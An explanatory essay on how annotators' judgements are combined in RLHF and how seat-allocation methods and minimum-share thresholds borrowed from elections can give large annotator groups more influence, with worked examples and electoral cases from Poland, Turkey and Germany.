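# Minimum-share cutoffs and size bias when feedback from different annotator groups is combined

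## What is being decided when feedback from many annotators is combined?

AI language models learn first from large bodies of text and then from judgements about their own answers. Many of those judgements come from annotators, people who compare two answers and pick the better one, rate an answer on a scale, or label a text as harmful or harmless. Annotators often disagree, and some of the disagreement is between groups that differ in country, politics, age or ethnicity. A developer who wants a single model has to merge the judgements, and the method used determines how much influence each group has.

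Electoral systems do something similar with votes. Election researchers have measured how two features of these systems can give large parties more than their share of seats. Many countries require a party to win a minimum share of the vote before it may enter parliament, and vote shares have to be rounded to whole seats. Both features have counterparts in the handling of human feedback, though how similar they are depends on what developers do with the judgements they collect.

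### From judgements to training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) divides its simplest form into four steps. First, annotators rank several of a model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmlessness. If more than one annotator has ranked the same outputs, the developer merges their rankings, perhaps by majority rule. The developer then uses the rankings to build a reward model, which scores outputs, including ones no annotator has seen, by predicting how much annotators would like them. Finally, a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

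A standard reward model gives each output one number. It predicts that an annotator will prefer the first of two outputs with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d), where *d* is the first output's number minus the second's. If 70 percent of annotators prefer the first output, the best-fitting *d* is about 0.85; if they split evenly, it is zero. The value of *d* therefore records how the judgements divided, but not which annotators preferred which output. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, call the result a "single majoritarian compromise" and add that later optimisation concentrates a model's behaviour around it.

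Humans are no longer the only source of reward. For mathematics and code, developers can check an answer against a known solution, and for open-ended tasks an AI judge can score answers against written criteria, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. An AI system can also replace the annotator in picking the better of two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that bias or overconfidence in the AI judge can distort the aim of training, which is why many systems keep some human supervision.

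Outsiders cannot easily tell how much human preference data still matters in 2026. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote in *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) that training had moved well beyond human feedback alone but that such feedback still played "a central role". Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers the company engages through data platforms. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists synthetic data, user interactions with its products, and data that the company and its vendors create. It has no separate entry for preference judgements, so their number could be large or small.

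Developers of open models publish more of their training recipes. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model trained on the preference dataset HelpSteer3, part of a public collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows the same recipe, and its reward model compares every pair of answers that the language model generates for a prompt. A reward model trained on a limited number of human judgements thus produces a much larger number of automatic ones. If one group had too much weight in the human judgements, the automatic ones would probably repeat the imbalance.

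### Too much influence, compared with what?

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they run it. The first objection it lists to the method is the question of whose feedback is used. A useful answer to that question requires numbers and a standard to judge them against.

Suppose a population has four groups, A, B, C and D, with 50, 27, 16 and 7 percent of its members, and D ends up with 5 percent of the influence on a trained model. That 5 percent is D's received share, the fraction that remains after the developer has chosen annotators, distributed the work and merged the results. Whether it is too small depends on D's target share, the fraction D should have under a stated standard. If the standard is share of the population, D's target is 7 percent and its received share is too small. But D's members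 might use the model more than other people do and make up 12 percent of its users. If the standard is share of users, D has less than half its target. D's members might also be only 3 percent of the people who sign up for annotation work, and if the standard is share of that pool, D has more than its target. Size bias is a systematic gap between received and target share that depends on how large a group is, so a claim of size bias can be true under one standard and false under another.

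In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) distinguish between the rater pool, the target population and the panel. The pool comes from PRISM, a public dataset that pairs people's ratings of model answers with their demographic details, and the target population is US adults. The panel is drawn from the pool to match census and survey figures on seven attributes, including age, religion and education. Each attribute is matched separately, so a panel with the right shares of women and older people may still have too few older women. Sana, Wu and Wells note that few public preference datasets include such detailed demographic information. For most of the others, outsiders can't compute a group's target share or its received share.

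Some annotation needs no target share for each group. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about some fact or about what a community thinks, or hold a kind of authority as representatives of the public. In the first role, an annotator who departs from the designers' view has made a mistake, and no group is entitled to a share of the outcome. Nor is any group entitled to a share when annotators supply evidence about plain facts, because their knowledge matters rather than the size of their group. Complaints about over-represented groups have force when annotators report what a community believes or speak on its behalf. Coyne found that technical reports often do not state the intended role, which makes it hard to judge from a published pipeline whether a missing group is a fault.

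### Filtering, allocation and aggregation

If we take the population as the standard, the target shares are 50, 27, 16 and 7 percent. A group can gain or lose influence at three steps.

Filtering determines whose feedback is counted. It starts with recruitment and continues when developers drop annotators or answers that look unreliable. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that, for an assistant Anthropic described in 2022, the company hired mainly experienced US workers from the platform MTurk and screened for the most prolific. It did not remove people for disagreeing with others, but recruitment had already narrowed the range of views, since the labellers were all in the United States, 68 percent were White, and about four in five were 45 or younger.

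Removing annotators later can also change the results substantially. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed annotators whose answers were highly inconsistent. This flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They favour such checks because they believe many responses express no real preference. Their results don't show whether the people removed came disproportionately from any one group.

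Allocation distributes places, which are indivisible units of influence such as a rater slot on an item or a seat on a panel. Designers sometimes set the numbers on purpose. For DIVE, a dataset of views on the safety of AI-generated images, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) recruited 23 to 25 raters from each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Each combination got roughly a thirtieth of the places, regardless of how common it is in the population. In other projects, the shares depend on how much work each annotator does. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 annotators in five countries, where the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. If every comparison counts equally in training, the busiest annotator may have almost ten times as much influence as the median one. Sana and colleagues prevent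 this by dividing each rater's contribution by the number of comparisons they supplied.

Chance also affects which groups are represented, because many projects assign a handful of annotators to each item at random. *NUTMEG* (2025), which presents a method for telling real disagreement from careless answers, simulated minorities of 10 to 50 percent with 3 to 15 annotators per item. Some items then get no minority annotator, which the paper notes also happens in real projects. With five annotators per item, the chance that none belongs to D is 0.93 to the fifth power, or about 70 percent. With fifteen, it is still 34 percent. In the data behind *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), many items have only one Black or one Asian annotator, so one person's answer has to represent the group. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) concluded that how many raters from each group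 an item needs was an open question that had received too little attention.

Aggregation merges the judgements that are left. A developer can pass on only the majority's verdict, or keep the proportions and record, for example, that 60 percent said yes. Developers face this choice often because annotators rarely all agree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated model responses, with about three people rating each response, and they differed in 85.3 percent of cases. The researchers then trained models on the same toxicity ratings merged in different ways. Keeping the disagreement in the data reduced toxicity by roughly 53 percent more than majority voting did.

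Losses at the three steps compound, even though none of the rules refers to D. If 1,000 annotators match the population's proportions and a quality filter drops one in ten from A, B and C but three in ten from D, D's share falls from 7 to 5.5 percent. With five random annotators per item, three quarters of the items have nobody from D. Most of the remaining items have a single annotator from D, and under majority rule on a yes-or-no question, that annotator's answer changes the result only when the other four split evenly.

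### The electoral parallel, and where rounding comes in

| In an election | In an annotation pipeline | With groups A to D |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for a party | Size of an annotator group | D has 7 percent |
| Seats | Places: rater slots, seats on a panel | Five slots on an item |
| Threshold: a minimum vote for winning any seat | Minimum-share cutoff: a level below which a group, an annotator or a judgement has no influence | A cutoff of 10 percent removes D |
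| District with its own seats | Item or batch with its own places | D may be absent from one item and present on the next |

The parallel is inexact in places. Voters choose their party, whereas researchers usually sort annotators into groups afterwards, by a shared trait or a pattern of judgements. An electoral threshold is also a written rule about parties, while an annotation filter mostly applies to individuals and affects groups indirectly.

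Allocating rater places among groups most closely resembles allocating seats among parties. Peters (2025), in *COMSOC Lecture 4*, presents seat allocation as one case of a general problem, dividing identical items among claimants of unequal strength, and gives the example of assigning train drivers to metro lines by passenger numbers. Each claimant has a quota, which is its share multiplied by the number of items. With 100 places, the quotas of A, B, C and D are 50, 27, 16 and 7, so no rounding is needed. With five places, they are 2.5, 1.35, 0.8 and 0.35. Places can't be split, so D gets either none or at least one, and one is nearly three times its quota. *Asymptotic bias of some election methods* (2011) examines whether such rounding errors systematically favour large or small parties, which depends on the rule. Divisor methods divide each group's size by a rising series of numbers and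 allocate places to the largest results first, and some of these methods favour large groups.

Rounding can also act as an unwritten cutoff. In *How to Tamper with a Parliament* (2026), a study of election manipulation, a party may clear the legal threshold and still win no seat. *Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions* (2026) describes the same effect in physics. When a researcher divides *K* samples among categories by a common rounding rule, any category with a share below 1/*K* can get none. A group's effective cutoff is the share it needs in practice, given how few places there are.

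All of this applies only when the units can't be divided. If a developer multiplies each judgement by a weight, D's judgements can have a combined weight of exactly 0.07 without rounding. Sana and colleagues tried both. One version trains on a panel of 145 people, where a 7 percent group is due 10.15 seats and their tolerance of a tenth would allow 10 or 11. The other keeps every rater and applies fractional weights. Rounding is also harmless when the numbers are large. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) divides 20,000 invitation letters and 80 cities among 42 groups of cities. Rounding hardly mattered for the letters, but the cities needed a proper rule, so the paper uses a divisor method that rounds up to give every group at least one.

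### Proportional representation as a proposal for AI

The idea of applying electoral proportionality to RLHF goes back at least to 2024, when Peters suggested in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* tracking how each rater fares across many prompts, so that a minority prevails on some of them. It is part of pluralistic alignment, a wider effort to make AI systems reflect several sets of values instead of a single average or majority view. Ali and colleagues summarise three forms that Sorensen and colleagues described in 2024: models that can take up a given perspective on request, models whose answers match the spread of views in a target population, and models that offer several reasonable answers. Group sizes matter most for matching a population, because a developer needs to know how common each view is to reproduce the spread.

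Two papers from 2026 continue the work on proportional methods. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* begins with the case of a language model trained on human feedback and is about finding sequences of decisions that give each group influence in proportion to its size. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* is about how a small number of rankings can represent those of a whole population, a task in which the number of places really is limited.

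However, nobody seems to have measured the size bias of a divisor method in an annotation pipeline. Peters's proposal uses a different voting rule, devised by the Swedish mathematician Phragmén. The closest practical case is the division of the 80 cities, which concerns invitations to an assembly rather than annotation. Rounding works the same way for rater slots as for seats, but it is not known how often developers use such a rule to divide so few slots that the rounding matters.

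## How does sharing out a fixed number of places favour large groups?

Suppose groups A, B, C and D make up 50, 27, 16 and 7 percent of the population, and a developer wants the ten raters on an item to match those shares. That would take 5, 2.7, 1.6 and 0.7 raters, which the developer has to round to whole numbers. Many parliaments allocate seats with a divisor method, which does this rounding. Kaminski (2026), in *Proportional representation primer*, counts about 50 countries that use the D'Hondt method for legislative elections and about ten that use the Sainte-Laguë method. In this example, the choice between the two determines whether D gets a rater.

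### Dividing ten places

A divisor method hands out places one at a time. At each step the developer divides every group's size by a number that depends on how many places the group already has, and the group with the largest result gets the next place. Under D'Hondt the divisors are 1, 2, 3 and so on, so A competes for its first place with 50, for its second with 50/2, or 25, and for its third with 50/3. Each of the ten largest results, in bold, gives its group a place.

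| Divisor | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **50** | **27** | **16** | 7 |
| 2 | **25** | **13.5** | 8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | **16.7** | **9** | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | **12.5** | 6.8 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | **10** | 5.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 | **8.3** | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1 |

A ends with six places, B with three, C with one and D with none. D's 7 is the thirteenth-largest number in the table, so D gets its first rater only when there are at least thirteen places.

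Sainte-Laguë uses the divisors 1, 3, 5 and so on. After getting its first place, A competes for the next with 50/3, or 16.7, instead of 25. Groups that already have places wait longer for another, so D's 7 moves up from thirteenth to eighth. A gets five places, B gets three, and C and D get one each.

Small changes to the divisors can change which groups get places. Kaminski describes a version of Sainte-Laguë, used in Norway and a few other countries, that starts with 1.4 instead of 1. This makes a first place harder to win. D's first result falls from 7 to 5 (7/1.4), so D loses its place to C, whose second result is 5.3.

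The Adams method uses the divisors 0, 1, 2 and so on. Division by zero is undefined, so by convention a group without a place is treated as having an infinitely large result, and larger groups go first. Jones, Ohlinger and Wilson (2025), in *Sequential Apportionments from Stationary Divisor Methods*, proved that every group gets one place and all later places follow the D'Hondt order. Of the ten places here, the first four go to the four groups, one each, and the other six go to A, B, A, A, C and B, in that order.

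| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact share of ten places | 5 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| D'Hondt | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sainte-Laguë | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Adams | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Jones and colleagues suggest thinking of size bias as a matter of timing, because D'Hondt favours large groups by giving them their places earlier. D's first place is the thirteenth under D'Hondt, the eighth under Sainte-Laguë and the fourth under Adams. With 100 places, all three methods give the groups 50, 27, 16 and 7. The order matters when there are fewer places, as there are on almost any annotation item. With five places, D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë both give three to A, one each to B and C, and none to D.

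To tell whether a method is biased, one has to average over many allocations, because a single result may be an accident of rounding. *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (Brill, Laslier and Skowron, 2016) divides ten seats among parties with 6, 7, 39 and 48 percent of the votes. D'Hondt gives them 0, 0, 4 and 6 seats, which leaves 13 percent of the voters with nothing. Sainte-Laguë gives them 1, 1, 4 and 4, so the largest party gets less than its exact share of 4.8 seats, and the two small ones together get 20 percent of the seats with 13 percent of the votes. Sainte-Laguë favours the small parties in this example, although it has no general tendency to do so.

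### The average gain and loss

Describing the same methods another way makes the average easier to find. Each method multiplies every group's share by a common number, chosen so that the results add up to ten after rounding. D'Hondt always rounds down, Sainte-Laguë rounds to the nearest whole number, and Adams always rounds up.

If we multiply the four shares by 10 and round down, we get 5, 2, 1 and 0, which is two places short. Multiplying by 12 gives 6, 3.24, 1.92 and 0.84, which round down to the D'Hondt result of 6, 3, 1 and 0. Raising the multiplier from 10 to 12 adds two places before rounding, split in proportion to group size: A gets 1, B 0.54, C 0.32 and D 0.14. Rounding down then removes each group's fraction, which has little to do with the group's size and averages about half a place over many allocations. Large groups therefore gain more from the higher multiplier than they lose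 to rounding on average, while small groups gain less than they lose.

The general formula follows from this. Let *n* be the number of groups, *p* a group's share, and *g* the fraction at which a method starts to round up. The divisor for a group's *k*-th place is then *k* − 1 + *g*. For D'Hondt *g* is 1, for Adams it is 0, and for Sainte-Laguë it is 1/2, which gives the divisors 1/2, 3/2, 5/2 and so on. These have the same effect as 1, 3, 5, since only their ratios matter. Rounding costs each group *g* − 1/2 places on average, or *n*(*g* − 1/2) places in total. The method returns that total in proportion to size, so the group gets back *np*(*g* − 1/2). Its average gain, in places, is

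(*g* − 1/2)(*np* − 1).

The gain is zero for a group of exactly average size, where *p* = 1/*n*, or 25 percent with four groups. Under D'Hondt, A gains 0.5 places on average and B 0.04, while C loses 0.18 and D 0.36. Under Adams, these signs reverse. Under Sainte-Laguë, the first factor is zero, so no group gains or loses on average.

The formula does not depend on the number of places, so D loses about 0.36 places whether there are ten to divide or a thousand. That is about half of the 0.7 places D is due out of ten, but only about half a percent of the 70 it is due out of a thousand.

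The argument about average fractions is only a sketch. Svante Janson gives a version of it in *Asymptotic bias of some election methods*, then proves the formula for fixed shares and a number of places drawn at random from a range that grows without limit. He also assumes that no exact numerical relation holds among the shares. The shares in the example break that assumption, since A is exactly as large as the other three groups together, but this makes little difference. If we average over every number of places from 1 to 100 and break ties by lot, D'Hondt gives A an average gain of exactly 0.5 places and D an average loss of exactly 0.36.

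Friedrich Pukelsheim, a mathematician who has written a standard work on seat allocation, derived the formula differently. *Seat Allocation and Seat Bias under the Jefferson–D’Hondt Method* (Boratyn, Słomczyński and Stolicki, 2025) summarises his approach. He let the shares vary at random, following any continuous distribution, and let the number of places grow. The fractions lost in rounding then spread evenly between zero and one, independently of the groups' shares. Schuster (2003) reports that under D'Hondt, the largest of three parties can expect about five extra seats in twelve elections. The formula gives the same result if every three-way split of the vote is equally likely, since the largest party then has 11/18 of the vote on average and an expected gain of 5/12 of a seat per election.

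Both proofs concern large numbers of places. Boratyn and colleagues report that in simulations the averages settle too slowly to be of much use for a single district with 3 to 20 seats. An annotation item with five raters is near the bottom of that range, so the formula is a poor guide to any one item. Janson also proved that in every allocation, a group's gain differs from the average by at most 1/2 + (*n* − 2)*p*/2 places. With four groups, D's gain under D'Hondt must lie between −0.93 and 0.21. D's exact share of ten places is 0.7, so winning one would mean a gain of 0.3, which is above the upper limit. D therefore gets nothing, however the other three groups split the remaining 93 percent.

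### Adding up over districts

If D'Hondt costs a small party a third of a seat in a parliament of several hundred, hardly anyone will notice. But most countries that use proportional representation divide their seats separately in each district, and the loss then occurs in every district. Flis, Slomczynski and Stolicki (2018), in *Pot and Ladle*, worked out the national result. Suppose a country has *s* seats in *c* districts, and *n* parties are large enough to win seats. A party with share *p* of those parties' votes then gets about

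*ps* + *pcn*/2 − *c*/2

seats. The first term is its proportional share. For the rest, they suggest imagining a shared meal: every party puts half a seat per district into a common pot and then takes some out with a ladle as big as its share of the vote. If the same parliament has more districts, the pot is bigger and large parties gain more.

In Poland's 2015 election, five national parties won seats in a 460-seat chamber elected from 41 districts. The largest party had 45 percent of the votes that counted towards seats, which excludes votes for parties below the legal threshold. Exact proportion would have given it 207 seats. The formula predicts 233, and the party won 235, enough for a majority. The smallest of the five had about 6 percent. Exact proportion would have given it 28 seats, but the formula predicts 14, and the party won 16. The Netherlands, by contrast, has a single national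 district with 150 seats. In 2017 its largest party won 33 seats, compared with 32.4 in exact proportion.

Flis and colleagues tested the formula on 84 parliamentary elections since 1945 in Croatia, the Czech Republic, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Spain. They used national vote totals and the numbers of seats and districts, with a correction for parties that stand only in some regions. For 94 percent of party results, the predicted number of seats was off by no more than 1.5 percent of all seats. In four elections, the formula assigned more than 4 percent of all seats to the wrong parties. Three of these were in Spain, where support for left-wing parties varied with the size of the district, and the fourth was in Luxembourg, which had only two districts that year.

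The overall accuracy figure slightly overstates how well the formula works. A quarter of the elections were Dutch, and the Netherlands is a single large district, where almost any proportional formula does well. An error of 1.5 percent is also about seven seats in Poland, which is a lot for a party that wins 16. The comparison with exact proportionality is better evidence, because the formula was much closer to the real result in the latest election in each of the other seven countries.

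Boratyn and colleagues later proved that the formula is exact under certain conditions, the most important being that the fractions a party loses in rounding average half a seat across districts. They showed that this holds approximately when there are many districts and a party's share in each one is an independent draw from a smooth distribution. For typical elections, they put the error in the average at no more than about a twentieth of a seat. Unlike the earlier results, theirs applies even when districts are small, provided there are many of them and they differ from one another.

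A large party's average gain also grows with the number of parties. Voters and politicians determine that number in an election, but in annotation the researcher does, by deciding how finely to sort people. If a researcher treats C and D as one group of 23 percent, D'Hondt gives the combined group two of the ten places, whereas separately they had one. Flis and colleagues calculate the average benefit of a merger as half the share of everyone outside it, which here is 0.385 places per allocation. Splitting has the opposite effect and helps the groups left whole. If a researcher leaves A whole and divides the rest of the population into nine groups, A's average gain rises from half a place to two, provided there are enough places for every group to win some. Two researchers with the same annotators and the same method could therefore give A different amounts of influence because one of them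 used finer categories.

### A thousand identical batches

Voters differ between districts, so a party that just misses a seat in one may just win a seat in another. Annotation can lack this variation, because a developer may decide once how many raters to take from each group and then use the same numbers for every batch. The rounding error is then the same in every batch.

With the same four groups in the same proportions, 1,000 batches of ten places each contain 10,000 places, of which D is due 700.

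| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact share | 5,000 | 2,700 | 1,600 | 700 |
| D'Hondt, one allocation of all 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,700 | 1,600 | 700 |
| D'Hondt, batch by batch | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Sainte-Laguë, batch by batch | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Adams, batch by batch | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

D'Hondt gives D 700 places if the developer divides all the places at once, but none if the developer divides them ten at a time. For batches of ten, the multi-district formula would give D 340 places, on the assumption that its rounding losses average half a place per batch. Here D loses 0.84 of a place in every batch, which is all it has before rounding.

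Sainte-Laguë has no size bias because its errors cancel over many different allocations. In this example the same allocation is repeated a thousand times, so the errors add up. C gets 1,000 places when it is due 1,600, and D gets 1,000 when it is due 700. The largest-remainder method first gives each group the whole part of its exact share, then gives the leftover places to the groups with the largest fractions. Janson shows that it also has no size bias on average, but here it gives 5, 3, 1 and 1, the same as Sainte-Laguë, so its totals have the same errors.

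Varying the batch size helps some methods more than others, because it evens out chance rounding errors but doesn't remove bias. Suppose there are ten batches, one of each size from 6 to 15 places, for a total of 105. The groups' exact shares are 52.5, 28.35, 16.8 and 7.35. Sainte-Laguë gives them 53, 29, 15 and 8 places, so most of its errors have cancelled. D'Hondt gives them 58, 29, 15 and 3. A's gain of 5.5 places and D's loss of 4.35 are close to the 5 and 3.6 that the formula predicts for ten allocations.

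When items have only a few raters, methods other than D'Hondt can also leave out a small group. With five places per item, Sainte-Laguë and simply rounding D's exact share of 0.35 to the nearest whole number both give D no places. Because a fixed rule rounds each item separately, D would get none of the 5,000 places over 1,000 items, although it is due 350.

### Where places are whole and where they are not

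This kind of bias can arise only at steps that allocate whole units, such as choosing the raters for an item or filling a panel. Recruitment also allocates whole places, but rounding hardly matters when a project recruits a thousand annotators at once. A majority verdict is an extreme case because each item has a single label, and one side determines it.

Later steps mostly work with continuous quantities, such as the proportion of raters who said yes or the fractional weights that Sana and colleagues used. These need no rounding, so the formula no longer includes the loss from rounding or the compensation for it.

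The order of the steps matters, however, because weighting cannot restore a group's share if the allocation gave that group no places. If a D'Hondt allocation over varied batches leaves D with 340 places out of 10,000, a developer can roughly double the weight of each of D's judgements to bring its share back to 7 percent, but this also roughly doubles the effect of each rater's mistakes.

Many projects avoid the problem unintentionally because they assign raters to items at random. If the pool matches the population, each slot has a 7 percent chance of going to D, however many slots there are. D then gets its exact share on average, although about 48 percent of ten-rater items have nobody from D. Projects that recruit equal numbers from every group also avoid the problem, because they don't round proportional shares. The bias is mainly a risk for developers who try to make every item or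 small batch proportional, which may look like the more careful design.

### Rounding by lot

A developer can keep the small proportional batches and remove the bias by assigning the last few places at random. Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) study such methods in *Sampford Apportionment Satisfies Threshold Monotonicity*. They require that each group get its exact share rounded down or up in every draw, and its unrounded share on average. They credit Geoffrey Grimmett with observing that a lottery can meet both requirements.

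With ten places, the groups first receive the whole parts of their exact shares, which are 5, 2, 1 and 0. This leaves two places. B, C and D have fractions of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 left over, which should be their chances of getting one more place. Since two of the three will get one, the developer only has to draw the group that misses out, choosing B with probability 0.3, C with probability 0.4 and D with probability 0.3. Over 1,000 separate draws, D can expect 700 places, and its total will usually fall between about 670 and 730. Identical batches are no longer a problem, because each has its own draw.

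With more groups, tossing a separate weighted coin for each and starting again whenever the wrong number of groups wins would distort the chances. In the example, C would get an extra place with probability 0.5625 instead of 0.6, and B and D would get one slightly too often. A method that the statistician Sampford devised for drawing samples gives each group exactly the right probability. It fills one of the remaining places by drawing a group with probability proportional to its fraction *f*, and the others by drawing with probability proportional to *f*/(1 − *f*). If the same group comes up twice, the whole draw starts again.

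Lotteries that agree on these averages can still differ in which groups tend to win together. This matters if a decision depends on several groups reaching a certain number of places between them, such as a majority of the raters on an item. Aziz and colleagues proved that under Sampford's method, an alliance's chance of reaching any given number of places never falls if every group in it is due at least as many places as before and every group outside it is due no more than before. They also found that with seven or more groups, no lottery that meets their two basic requirements can satisfy a stronger condition, which compares an alliance whose members all gain with another whose members all lose while the remaining groups change freely.

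A lottery corrects the totals over many batches but does less for any single batch. D has no rater in 30 percent of the ten-place batches, compared with 48 percent under plain random assignment. If a developer draws a panel only once, a group that loses the draw has no later batch to make up for it. The lottery's advantage over plain random assignment also shrinks as the number of places falls. With five raters per item, D is absent from 65 percent of items under the lottery and about 70 percent under plain random assignment.

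## What does a minimum-share cutoff do in an election?

An electoral threshold excludes a small party however many seats there are to divide, while rounding excludes one only when there are few seats. Kaminski gives 5 percent as the most common threshold for a single party, with Germany, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Poland as examples. Denmark requires 2 percent and Mexico 3, while Finland, the Netherlands and Portugal have no legal threshold. Turkey required 10 percent until 2022 and now requires 7.

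Thresholds change an election in two ways, which political scientists call the mechanical and psychological effects, terms that go back to Maurice Duverger's work in the 1950s. The mechanical effect occurs after people vote. Votes for parties below the threshold don't count toward seats, and the remaining parties divide the seats among themselves. The psychological effect is that voters and politicians act differently because they know about the threshold.

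### Dropping some votes and scaling up the rest

Suppose parties A, B, C and D win 50, 27, 16 and 7 percent of the vote, and the threshold is 10 percent. D's votes don't count, and the other three parties share all the seats based on the remaining 93 percent. Dividing their shares of the vote by 0.93 gives the second row of the table. The third row shows D'Hondt without a threshold, using the ten batches of 6 to 15 places from the previous section.

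| Percent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the vote | 50 | 27 | 16 | 7 |
| 10 percent threshold, no rounding | 53.8 | 29.0 | 17.2 | 0 |
| D'Hondt over ten batches, no threshold | 55.2 | 27.6 | 14.3 | 2.9 |

The cutoff multiplies the shares of A, B and C by the same factor, about 1.075, so A still has 3.1 times as much as C. But in percentage points, A gains 3.8 of D's 7 points, B 2.0 and C 1.2. A had exactly half the vote before the cutoff, so the other three parties together could block it, but the extra 3.8 points give it a majority.

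D'Hondt raises A's share by slightly more, but it lowers C's share as well as D's, leaving A with 3.9 times C's share. A medium-sized party such as C can therefore gain from a threshold and lose from D'Hondt's rounding.

Parliaments with a threshold apply it first and round to whole seats afterwards, so a large party can gain from both steps. In Poland's 2015 election, the largest party, Law and Justice, won 37.6 percent of all votes, which would be 173 seats. The thresholds removed about a sixth of the votes, which raised its share by 34 seats to 207. Rounding added another 28, for a total of 235. A majority required 231 seats, so neither gain would have been enough alone.

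The two steps also interact, because the average gain from D'Hondt depends on how many parties are left. With ten places, removing D adds 0.38 places to A's exact share but cuts A's average rounding gain from 0.5 to 0.31 places, because one fewer party loses fractions. A's total gain rises from 0.5 to 0.68 places, which is less than the sum of the two separate effects.

### How lost votes produce majorities

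Let *v* be a party's share of all votes and *w* the share that the threshold removes. Before rounding, the party gets *v*/(1 − *w*) of the seats, which is more than half whenever *w* is greater than 1 − 2*v*. A party with 44 percent of the vote gets a majority of the seats if the threshold removes more than 12 percent of all votes. For a party with 34 percent, the threshold must remove more than 32 percent.

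Turkey's 2002 election far exceeded the second figure. Delemazure, Freeman and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds*, report that 46 percent of the votes were lost and that a party with 34 percent won almost two thirds of the seats. That party had 34/54, or 63 percent, of the remaining votes, so the threshold accounts for nearly all of the seats it won beyond its 34 percent share. They also report heavy losses in the German state of Saarland in 2022 and in France's 2019 election to the European Parliament. The figure for Germany's 2025 federal election comes from the federal returning officer's table of final results, the Bundeswahlleiterin's *Korrekturen zum endgültigen Ergebnis im Bundesgebiet*.

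| Election | Threshold | Votes lost | Other parties' shares multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey 2002 | 10% | 46% | 1.85 |
| Saarland 2022 | 5% | 22% | 1.28 |
| France 2019 (European Parliament) | 5% | 19.8% | 1.25 |
| Germany 2025 | 5% | 13.7% | 1.16 |

Whether a small party clears the cutoff can decide whether a larger one wins a majority, as two German state elections show. In Saarland, the Social Democrats won an absolute majority of seats with 43.5 percent of the vote, because 22 percent of votes went to parties below the cutoff. In Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026, the far-right AfD won slightly more, 43.8 percent, but just missed a majority, according to n-tv's *Vorläufiges Ergebnis* (2026). BSW, a small party founded in 2024, had narrowly cleared 5 percent, which put an AfD majority out of reach, as n-tv's *BSW nimmt 5-Prozent-Hürde* (2026) reported on election night.

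In the federal election of February 2025, BSW won 2,472,947 votes, or 4.981 percent, and missed the 5 percent threshold by 9,529 votes. The parties that went on to govern, the CDU, CSU and SPD, won 44.9 percent of all votes but 52.1 percent of the votes that counted toward seats. Their share of those votes would have been about 49.2 percent if BSW had reached the threshold. Fewer than 10,000 votes out of nearly 50 million therefore decided whether these parties could form a majority on their own. The 76,138 votes for SSW, a party of the Danish minority, did count toward seats because Germany exempts parties of national minorities from the threshold.

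BSW blamed counting errors and believed it was due 35 seats, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. Parliament refused a recount, and in November 2026 the Federal Constitutional Court announced that it had rejected the party's complaint because it lacked specific evidence of an error. *BSW-Wahlbeschwerde abgelehnt* (Rath, 2026) reports that the decision was unanimous. It concerned the count, so the court did not need to rule on the threshold.

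Thresholds are generally sensitive in this way. *How to Tamper with a Parliament* used simulations with real election data to look for the most effective way to move a small number of votes to benefit a chosen party. When another party stood just above the threshold, moving 0.25 percent of the votes sometimes gained the chosen party 4.4 percent of all seats, and in one case 12.5 percent.

### How voters and parties adapt

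The figures for lost votes include only people who still voted for a party below the threshold. Others expect their favourite party to miss the threshold and vote for a larger one. Kaminski adds that candidates and party leaders avoid investing in parties with poor prospects, and that small parties merge. If C and D in the example ran as one party, they would have 23 percent, and a 10 percent threshold would exclude no party.

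To estimate how many voters adapt, Delemazure and colleagues ran a survey around France's 2024 European election. They recruited 3,046 people through social media, and a research company recruited another 1,000. Participants reported how they intended to vote and how they would rank the parties if the ballot allowed it. Between 5 and 29 percent intended to vote for a larger party even though they ranked a smaller one first. That range is too wide to use for correcting official results, but it suggests that a threshold affects more people than just those whose votes are lost.

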